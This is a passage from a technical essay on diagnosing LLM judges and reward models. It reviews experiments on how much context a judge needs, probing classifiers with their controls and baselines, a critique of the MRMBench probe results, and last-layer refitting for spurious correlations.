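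Giving a judge more context can also make it less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and fabricated answers. When the judge saw the question and answer without the supporting knowledge, it flagged 54% of the correct answers. When it saw only the answer, it flagged 20%, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5.) They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and mark down anything different. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

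### How much LLM judges gain from the source

Kumar and colleagues, all at the company Hosho, tested judges on seven public datasets, varying only what the judge received. The clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, where the judge decides whether a document supports a claim and human labels provide the correct answers. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims, 100 from each of eleven sub-datasets. The three judges' balanced accuracies were 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it did far worse than any of the three did with it.

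The narrow range without the document is consistent with the input limiting the judges' performance. But it covers only three judges, and Kumar and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish a ceiling for more capable ones.

Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 predictions, each with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their threshold, though 50 of the results went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed, but all three that compared the judges on LLM-AggreFact passed. They kept the record in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't verify that the predictions were written before the experiments.

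Some of the other results depend on what counts as finding an error. In RAGTruth, the dataset with the building-cost question, annotators marked the passages that were wrong, and the judge wrote complaints in its own words. When a small language model decided which complaints matched which marks, giving the judge the source raised the share of marked errors found from 65% to 91%. When a complaint only had to quote the marked text to match, the share fell from 95% to 92%. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that it matched nearly every marked error. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because the judge gives one verdict per claim.

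We can also check whether the gain appears on the errors that depend on the missing information. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the output, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The rank correlation between the coding and the gain was 0.65. It was 0.58 without two sets of translations from English, on which the source text made the judge worse.

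A small gain from showing the judge more information doesn't mean that it already had what it needed. On HaluEval's long-document summaries, adding the source document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Whether a summary is faithful depends on the document, so the more likely explanation is that the judge couldn't use a text that long. Asking it to restate the document first reduced balanced accuracy to 0.665.

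Missing input does more harm when a system acts on the judge's reports. In a test of instruction following, language models revised their answers after criticism from a judge that saw only the answers. The share of constraints they satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Telling them to revise without giving them a report raised it to 87%. In a smaller run where the judge also saw the user's request, but not the constraints, the share still fell by 8 points.

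### Which material helps, and how much of it

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question and might supply it in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565 with the summary alone, 0.552 with a correct human-written reference summary added, 0.769 with the article instead, and 0.618 with both the article and the reference. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had the article alone and 70% when it had both.

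They attribute the harm from the reference summary to the fact that an article can have many acceptable summaries. A faithful sentence may cover something the reference leaves out, and a judge comparing the two texts then marks it as unsupported. On HaluEval questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference alone and 0.852 with the supporting knowledge. A developer who tested only the reference on the news summaries might have concluded that the judge's input was complete when it lacked the article.

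The judge may need only a small part of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which did not meet the criterion the team had set in advance.

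The share of errors found is weak evidence that the judge needed those sentences, because it still found 87.0% when it received everything except them. False complaints nearly tripled without them, which is better evidence, though that figure is based on 33 error-free answers.

### Material the judge receives and barely uses

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem in reward models for mathematics. These judges received the problem statement, but removing it hardly changed their scores. The Salesforce researchers tested two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. One Llama model scores the finished solution. The other three models score each step, and the researchers used the score for the last step.

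The study sampled 32 solutions to each question from four sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench). For the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed the score less than deleting half the solution's steps or deleting everything except the final answer.

They also measured how leaving out the question affected the reward model's selection of solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. With 16 solutions per problem and the smaller Skywork model, the chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it wasn't. The table gives the results for all four models with eight solutions, averaged over four datasets.

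| Reward model | Generator alone | Best of 8, with the question | Question removed | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 8B, finished solution | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

These drops look small partly because some of the reward models add little to begin with. The Skywork models improve on the generator's accuracy by only about 2 points, so they have little gain to lose. The Llama models add 8 to 10 points and lose between a fifth and a third of that gain when the question is removed. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but the Llama models clearly keep most of their gain without the question.

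The last column shows that the models sometimes use the question. When given a question from another problem, both Llama models chose worse solutions than the generator produced on its own. Changing the numbers in the question also moved the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent more than whether it is correct. The data also fit a weaker conclusion, that the question contributed little to the judge's assessment of these particular solutions. A worked solution often repeats the question's numbers and goal, so deleting the question may remove little information. Every candidate also attempted the right problem, so the judge had little occasion to penalise one for answering the wrong problem. The removal test can't show how the judge would treat a well-reasoned solution to a misread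 question unless the test set includes such solutions.

Training can teach a reward model to neglect the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that preference datasets rarely repeat a pair of answers under different prompts. A reward model can therefore reduce the Bradley-Terry loss by learning which answers look better in general. When they replaced the prompts given to QRM-Llama3-8B with others from two of its training datasets, the score differences between answers stayed centred near their original values.

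They turn this test into a measurement. For a pair of answers, let Δ(x) be the score difference under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number g for which

average over x of σ(Δ(x) − g) = 1/2

where the average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce those two answers. Suppose three equally likely prompts give differences of 2, 1 and 0. Then g is 1, and under the prompt with a difference of 2, half of the judge's preference has nothing to do with the prompt.

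*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that a new prompt may shift the scores of two answers by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. But the shift matters to a developer who picks the best answers across many prompts. In the paper's experiments, replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction lowered the correlation between average scores and average human ratings across prompts from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. So a developer should measure how changing the prompt affects the kind of decision the judge will make.

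### Changes with other causes

Extra text can make a judge complain more, even when the text is irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the source of a different item, matched for task and length. The share of marked errors it found rose from 60.7% to 76.1%, about half the gain from the true source, which raised it to 92.3%. But false complaints per error-free answer also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9, whereas the true source reduced them to 7.5. The test therefore needs an irrelevant document of the same length as a control, and it has to count false complaints as well as errors found, because otherwise a useless document can appear to help.

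Distraction, by contrast, can hide part of a real gain. When Kumar and colleagues placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors found fell from 92.3% to 87.3%. A developer who adds a full tool log may likewise see little improvement because the relevant line is hard to find. Testing a short extract as well as the whole log helps to show whether the line was hard to find or the log contained nothing useful.

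Added text may also give the answer away. In the HaluEval test, the correct answers repeated the reference, so the judge could accept them by matching words, and it wrongly flagged only 4.4% of them. Kumar and colleagues consider its success on fabricated answers a fairer comparison. On those, the judge did only slightly better with the reference than with the supporting knowledge, at 88.2% against 85.0%. A tool log can also give the answer away if it records whether the task passed its final check. The judge then becomes more accurate without necessarily being able to assess the work, and the gain disappears when it is used on logs without that record. To detect this problem, a developer can check whether simple word matching against the added text does as well as the judge.

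Removing material can cause errors just because the judge has rarely seen inputs with gaps. *Poolwise* therefore uses several replacements for the prompt, including a generic instruction, random prompts of similar length, closely related prompts and paraphrases. If errors increase with unrelated prompts but not with paraphrases, that is better evidence that the judge uses the prompt's content.

Even a genuine drop doesn't show which feature the judge was using. In the music study, removing the audio lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5-Omni's quality ratings and the experts' from 0.11 to 0.01, so the audio mattered. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski played the judge a different clip made for the same prompt, the judge's quality rating didn't follow the experts' rating of that clip. Further analysis linked the judge's rating to how well the music matched the prompt, a different feature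 of the same audio.

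## Testing whether a feature is encoded in the judge

A judge's input may contain all the information it needs, but the judge may lose some of that information before the readout. A developer with access to the judge's activations can check for this by training a probe on them to predict a specific feature, such as factual correctness, harmfulness or verbosity. Such a probe is easy to train, but a high score does not always mean that the judge encodes the feature.

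### Fitting the probe

If the feature is whether an answer contains a factual error, the developer collects a few thousand answers and has people fact-check and label each one. The labels shouldn't come from the judge's own scores, because the probe would then learn to predict those scores. It also helps to include both an accurate and an inaccurate answer to each prompt, because if most of the inaccurate answers were about medicine, a probe could do well just by detecting medical vocabulary.

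Next, the developer runs each prompt and answer through the judge with its weights frozen, and saves the activations at one layer and token position. In a reward model, the obvious choice is the final layer at the last token, because the readout takes its input from there.

The probe is usually a logistic regression:

P(error) = σ(v·h + c)

Here v is a vector of weights and c is a constant. Fitting minimises the average log loss plus a penalty λ‖v‖², which limits memorisation. The developer fits the probe on one set of prompts, chooses λ on a second and reports the score on a third. All the answers to a prompt belong in the same set, since their representations are similar.

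For pairs where exactly one answer has the error, the probe computes σ(v·(h₁ − h₂)) from the two representations, which cancels anything the prompt contributes equally to both. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, built probes of this form for the preference label itself. They subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's, labelled the difference 1, and added a copy with the sign reversed, labelled 0. Without the reversed copies, every example would have the same label, and a probe could score 100% without using its input.

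The best layer varies. Huo and colleagues tried four layers in each of two reward models and got the best results from the top one. Sinha and colleagues found that preference information in three small language models was concentrated in the early-middle or middle-late layers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour did best around layers 32 to 48 and slightly worse near the end. A developer who tries every layer should choose among them using the second set of prompts, as with λ.

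### Other explanations for a high score

A probe that always gives the more common label can look accurate. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), the best probe predicted which ingredients a language model would leave out of a dish with 83.8% accuracy, only 6.4 points above the baseline. Alongside accuracy, the developer should report how often the more common label occurs, or use a measure that doesn't depend on this, such as AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the feature gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen answer without it, with ties counted as half. A probe that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

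Training probes on shuffled labels tests the probing procedure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with ten permutations and three training runs. On a task with a 50% baseline, the shuffled probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels reached almost 100%. If a shuffled probe beats the baseline on held-out prompts, the training and test sets probably overlap or the developer has tuned the probe on the test data.

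Fully shuffled labels have no pattern that a probe could carry over to new data, so a test that uses them misses some kinds of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes,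 didn't reliably increase it.

Whole answers, unlike words, don't recur in the test data, and Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* notes that it is less clear how to use control tasks for properties of sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found one way, using probes that predicted whether activations from a step of written reasoning would help a model answer directly. Activations from later steps helped less often, so one control gave every step position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. For a judge, the same controls could use the system that wrote each answer instead of the step position. If a probe can learn a random label for each system, the representation encodes which system wrote each answer, and the error probe may only have learned which systems make more errors. Shuffling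 the real labels within each system's answers gives a comparison that controls for this.

Both low and high selectivity can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a high control score, which lowers selectivity, needn't come from the probe, because a representation that identifies the word already contains what the random tag depends on. A probe with high selectivity may detect only a correlate of the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself.

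*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's output largely to two features in the model's earliest layer, both of which respond to derogatory words. When either was active, the predicted output moved by more than 17 points. A probe like this might miss a politely worded threat.

To check for such shortcuts, a developer can train a second probe on surface features alone, such as length, word counts and formatting, and see how much the activations improve on its predictions. The developer can also use residualisation, which removes what the surface features predict before fitting the probe. This can remove too much, because if inaccurate answers really are longer, removing what length predicts also removes some information about accuracy. Testing the probe on answers where the surface feature doesn't match the feature of interest, such as toxic answers without slurs, gives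 clearer evidence.

Belinkov also describes training probes on a copy of the network with random weights. These probes can often decode a surprising amount. This control shows whether training produced the information, which matters less here because a readout can use information regardless of where it came from. A probe on the base model is more useful. If the base model encodes a feature and the judge doesn't, the judge's training removed it, and the developer has reason to change that training before trying a larger backbone. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that two of six preference-training methods made chosen and rejected answers harder to separate linearly in two of their three models.

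### Description length

Accuracy also hides how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In their online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels at a flat rate and trains a probe on them. The probe's probabilities then encode the next block of labels, the sender retrains on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels the total is

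L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | h)

where the sum covers all the later labels, each predicted by the latest probe. The total is small if the probe learns the feature from few examples. It is close to the usable-information measure H_V, except that it also counts the cost of learning.

In ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the code for the real tags was still shorter, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random tags. In the next layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, and the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov also found that changing the probe's size affected code length much less than accuracy.

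When labels are imbalanced, the probe's code length needs a lower baseline than the flat rate of 1 bit per answer. If 91% of answers have the same label, the label frequencies alone reduce the code length to about 0.44 bits per answer. A probe that reaches 0.5 bits then appears to halve the code length, although it has learned nothing from the representations.

### MRMBench and its missing baseline

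Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a probe-based benchmark for reward models that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the others from *HelpSteer* (2023), which has separate ratings of each answer for those five attributes. An easy version merges the ratings into two classes and a hard version into three. The probe is a linear classifier on the final layer's activations at the end token. It is trained for one pass over roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers and tested on about 1,000.

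On the easy harmlessness task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.4%, and GPM-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model from the same family, scored 90.9%. Huo and colleagues conclude from results like these that reward models trained on preference data capture human preferences in their representations.

The paper doesn't report majority-class rates for the test sets, and some of its scores are suspiciously similar. RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM-13B have the same six scores on the easy version, to within 0.1 points. (UltraRM's are in a different order, apparently because its helpfulness score was put in the last column by mistake.) A third reward model, with 3 billion parameters, matches RM-Gemma-2B to within 0.2 points. Unrelated models are very unlikely to agree this closely unless their probes gave almost every answer the same label.

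Other scores support this. RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5% on easy harmlessness and 45.5% on hard harmlessness. These add up to 100%, as they would if each probe gave every example the same label and the two probes gave opposite labels. It scored 71.7% on both versions of helpfulness, which define the "helpful" class in the same way. The repeated values, including 54.5% for harmlessness and 90.9% for complexity, are therefore almost certainly majority-class rates. (GPM's 90.9% for harmlessness is a coincidence.) Counting the labels in the test sets would show whether they are.

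| Feature | Largest class in training data | Repeated test score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53.1% | 54.5% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58.2% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 60.4% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 68.2% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 86.6% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 75.2% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

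If this reading is right, only harmlessness gives clear evidence of encoding. With UltraRM's scores put back in order, the best of the 35 models beats the repeated score by 3.6 points on helpfulness, 2.7 on correctness and no more than 0.3 on the other three. Constant answers would average 74.4% across the six tasks, close to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 75.2% and above Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 71.8%.

The low scores don't show that the other features are missing. The repeated scores suggest that 72% of the helpfulness test answers are helpful, compared with 58% in training, so a well-fitted probe would call too many test answers unhelpful. Its accuracy could fall below the majority rate even if it ranked the answers well. AUROC would have shown how well it ranked them.

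Some of the probes also seem to be badly fitted. RM-Mistral-7B scored 67.3% on the easy, two-class version of harmlessness and 79.3% on the hard, three-class version. Merging classes can't make a right answer wrong, so the three-class probe's answers, merged into two classes, would have been at least 79.3% accurate on the same test answers. The easy probe therefore missed linearly decodable information in the representation that would have raised its accuracy by at least 12 points. One pass through the data at a low learning rate may not have been enough to fit it.

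Even the harmlessness result needs a further control, because a probe could predict the label from the prompt's subject. In the paper's examples, the harmful answer is about tracking another person's location and the harmless one is about taking brownies to a school cake drive. A probe that detected only the subject would classify both correctly. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt would rule this out. It is also unclear how much of the gap between 80.4% and 90.9% comes from preference training, since the paper describes its baselines as trained on preference data in one place and not trained on it in another.

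Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. On every dimension, the probe scores had correlations above 0.8 with the language models' win rates. But the reward models used two different backbones and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data or a larger backbone could improve both the probe score and the reward model without the first causing the second.

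### Why distance to a centroid doesn't show use

The same paper proposes "inference-time probing" to find out which features a reward model relies on for a particular answer. For each feature, it groups the representations of validation answers by label and computes the centre c of each group. It then measures how far a new answer's representation is from each centre:

d = ‖h − c‖

Huo and colleagues take a small distance to mean that the reward depends heavily on that feature. For example, an exchange that began "How to make a pipe bomb?" was close to the harmlessness centres, so they infer that its reward depended on harmfulness.

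The formula doesn't contain the readout weights w, so it can't measure what the readout uses. In the invented mitochondria example, answer B has length 3 and error 1. Suppose the centre of the inaccurate answers is at the same point, so the distance is zero. If we change the readout's weight on the error from −0.4 to 0, the score no longer depends on the error, but the distance is still zero. The difference in score between an answer and a centre is w·(h − c), which depends only on the part of h − c that lies along w. An answer can therefore be far from the centre in directions perpendicular to w without any effect on its score.

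The pipe-bomb result could also be explained more simply by topic. The harmlessness centres come from a safety dataset, and the other centres come from general requests. A question about bombs resembles the safety prompts, so its representation could be close to the harmlessness centres regardless of what determines the reward.

Distance may still be useful as a warning that a reward is unreliable. When Huo and colleagues discarded samples far from every centre in training a language model, its win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. This fits the idea that rewards are less reliable for unfamiliar answers, which could be true even if distance doesn't measure reliance on any feature.

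A measure of whether the judge uses a feature has to include the readout. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, computes the cosine between a feature's direction in the representation and the readout weights w. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The library extracted a verbosity direction from both a Skywork reward model and ArmoRM, but only Skywork's readout weights pointed noticeably along it, with a cosine of 0.323 compared with −0.052 for ArmoRM.

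### Features that the task never needed

A network can encode a feature that didn't help it in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze the networks and probed for tense on a separate, balanced set of sentences.

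In the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, a probe for tense reached 82.2% accuracy after the network was trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.4% after it was trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object, and for three recurrent networks. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 61% in both conditions, still above the 50% baseline.

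A second experiment used strings of the letters a and b instead of natural language. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the trained network's representation well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information and did the main task about as well.

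These were small recurrent networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges. But a reward model also starts from a pretrained network, which has learned far more about text than word vectors contain, and its representation has thousands of coordinates. We should expect a probe to find many features in it that preference training did not train the score to use.

### What each result supports

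If an error probe does well and passes these controls, then a linear function can recover something closely tied to the error from that layer and position, on answers like those in the test. If the layer is the readout's own input, the judge could in principle also be repaired without changing the backbone. Subtracting a multiple of v from the readout weights w would make the score fall as the probe's estimate of an error rises. Whether this improves the verdicts depends on how the error interacts with everything else in the score.

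A good probe score doesn't show that the judge ignores the error. A simple first check is to treat the judge's score as a probe with one input. If the fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.9 for errors and the score has 0.5, the information is available but the score doesn't track it on these answers. Correlated features can also make this check misleading. If the inaccurate answers are longer, the scores of a judge that penalises errors but rewards length might show no overall relation to errors.

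When the probe fails, the developer first has to show that it could have succeeded. Belinkov recommends comparing the probe with a baseline and an upper bound, such as human performance or a dedicated model trained on the full input. If the dedicated model detects errors with an AUROC of 0.9 and the probe reaches 0.52, the information was in the input but the probe couldn't recover it from the representation. If both are near 0.5, the labels may be too noisy or too few. If the probe's score still rises as the developer adds training answers, that also suggests there is too little data.

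Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. One reason to agree is that, in a reward model with a linear readout, the score is itself a linear function of h. If no linear function of h predicts the error better than chance, the score doesn't either. A convincing negative result at the readout's input therefore shows that the score doesn't track the error on these answers, though the error could be either missing from h or encoded nonlinearly.

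Either way, the result covers only the feature the developer chose to label, which Belinkov lists among the method's limits. For example, a probe for factual errors can't show that the judge's mistakes come from something else.

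## Refitting the last layer of classifiers and reward models

Refitting the last layer is a more direct test than a single-feature probe of whether the judge weights its features badly, because the new layer predicts the quality label itself. The developer freezes the rest of the judge, trains a new last layer on a small set of examples where a suspected spurious feature does not predict the label, and compares the old and new verdicts on test data. If accuracy rises a lot on the cases where the spurious feature used to mislead the judge, the representation already held useful features and the old last layer weighted them badly. If accuracy barely rises, the features may be missing, a linear layer may be unable to use them, or the refit may have been poor.

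### The procedure

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting, for image and text classifiers. Kirichenko and colleagues sort examples into groups by label and spurious feature. For example, online comments might fall into four groups, depending on whether they are toxic and whether they mention a religion. In real data some groups are tiny, so a classifier can fail on them and still have high average accuracy. They therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst.

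The refit has four steps:

1. Run the frozen classifier on labelled examples that it didn't train on, save the representation h of each, and rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Keep all the examples in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Fit a logistic regression from h to the label, with a penalty λΣ|wⱼ| on the weights. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, this one sets many weights to exactly zero.
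4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random samples and average the weights.

To choose λ, they fit on half of the held-out examples and check worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on both halves.

These details matter for diagnosis because a poor refit can make an ignored feature look missing. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the original classifier's worst-group accuracy was 55.6%. Refitting on held-out comments raised it to 70.1%, but refitting on a balanced part of the training data raised it only to 58.0%. A developer who tried only the second refit would have concluded that the representation contained little more useful information. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this gap to the network having already fitted the training examples, which makes the representations of those examples differ from those of new examples in the same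 group.

The penalty matters when the balanced set is small. One refit used about 500 images and a representation with 2,048 coordinates, so the readout could easily have memorised the labels. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

### Birds on the wrong background

Those 500 images came from Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the label in 95% of training images. The background is the spurious feature, and the bird, which determines the label, is the core feature.

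Kirichenko and colleagues first tested the classifier without the background. They trained a network on Waterbirds after pretraining it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. When they left out all the mismatched training images, it scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the classifiers trained with backgrounds had learned to recognise birds nearly as well, but the background overrode what they had learned when it was present.

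This test works on images because an image editor can cut out the background. Most features of text, such as an answer's length, can't be removed this way, so refitting the last layer is more practical for them. The table shows how refitting changes worst-group accuracy in four datasets.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Original readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
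| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The refit also worked on networks trained without any examples from the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

The gains on text are smaller and leave the worst group well below the average. Some of the remaining error could come from missing features, but training the whole network didn't help much. Group DRO, which trains every layer to reduce the loss on the worst group, reached 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. It needs group labels for the entire training set, while the refit needs them only for the held-out examples.

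Refitting the last layer can lower average accuracy even when the diagnosis is right. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on data with the same group proportions as the training set, because the background is a useful clue there. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 18 points, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

### Decoding a feature from a classifier that never uses it

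The Dominoes images, which each stack one picture on top of another, are a harder test. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. Only the bottom picture determines the label, but in the hardest setting the top digit matches the label in every training image.

Networks trained this way relied entirely on the digit, so their worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images where the two halves conflicted. Their representations still contained information about the bottom half, though their outputs didn't show it. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the frozen representations, using balanced images, it separated 7s from 9s with about 99% worst-group accuracy and also did well on coats and dresses.

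Blacking out the top half would have been a less reliable test. A handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty top half as evidence for a 1 and still base its answer on that half.

Decoding fell well short for cars and trucks. To measure how much the networks had learned about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues trained control networks on the top digits alone, then refitted their last layers on the full images. The controls reached 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. The original network did about as well as the control on vehicles, so it had learned little about them from training on the full images. It also did about as well on clothes, but there the features learned from digits were already good enough. A developer who wants to know whether a new last layer could work doesn't need to know which images the features came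 from.

When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images instead of all of them, the refit layer predicted the label from the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, in all three versions. Human preference labels rarely match a surface feature perfectly, so a real judge's training data is closer to this case.

### Do the new labels do the work?

The refit uses labels that were not in the original readout's training data. These labels may train the readout on a new target. If so, the gain shows the value of 500 well-chosen labels and is only weak evidence about the old representation. A linear readout can't compute new features, but it can use any linear combination of thousands of coordinates, including ones that the original training didn't require.

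We can test this by using the same labels to train a model's encoder (the layers below the readout) as well as its readout. Kirichenko and colleagues ran several such comparisons, all with balanced held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| What trains on the balanced labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the original classifier | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Its last two layers, restarted | 93.1% | 87.2% |
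| Its last block of layers, restarted | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| The whole network, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| The whole network, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Last layer only, on unchanged ImageNet features | 88.7% | 73.1% |

A network that started from random weights did far worse with the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain the result. Retraining part of the encoder didn't improve on the refit either. But a few hundred labels are too few to train many layers well, so a new encoder might still do better with a larger set.

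The last row shows how much of the information came from pretraining. ImageNet features reached 88.7% on Waterbirds without any training on that dataset, so training on it added only about 4 points, compared with 15 on CelebA. The equivalent check for a reward model is to fit a readout on the base language model too. If it does as well as the readout refitted on the reward model, the useful features probably came from pretraining.

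None of these comparisons included further training of the original classifier's whole encoder on the new labels, which is the comparison a developer with a finished judge would most want. Suppose refitting the judge's readout gives 75% accuracy on held-out pairs and training all of its layers on the same labels gives 85%. Then relying on a linear readout of h lowered the judge's accuracy by up to 10 points, either because h lacked some information or because h encoded it nonlinearly. If both give 75%, the developer has no evidence that a new encoder would help with that many labels.

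The objection is stronger if the new labels follow a different standard. The definition of a waterbird is the same in both sets. But a reward model's original raters may have liked long answers, while the new raters were told to ignore length. The result of the refit would then partly reflect the change in instructions. To separate the two effects, the developer can also refit on an equal number of unbalanced pairs labelled by the new raters. If the balanced pairs improve the model more, that is better evidence that the spurious feature was the problem.

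### When worst-group accuracy rises for another reason

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the procedure to a classifier meant to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. In the training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and no malignant image did. The researchers created the missing group, malignant images with patches, by pasting patches onto malignant images for both the refit and the test.

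| Group | Original readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |

The worst group's 21-point improvement is weaker evidence of an ignored feature than it looks, because accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points. Average accuracy across the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The refitted readout mostly just calls more lesions malignant. We should expect a shift in this direction, because only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set. Changing the constant b in the old readout might have had much the same effect.

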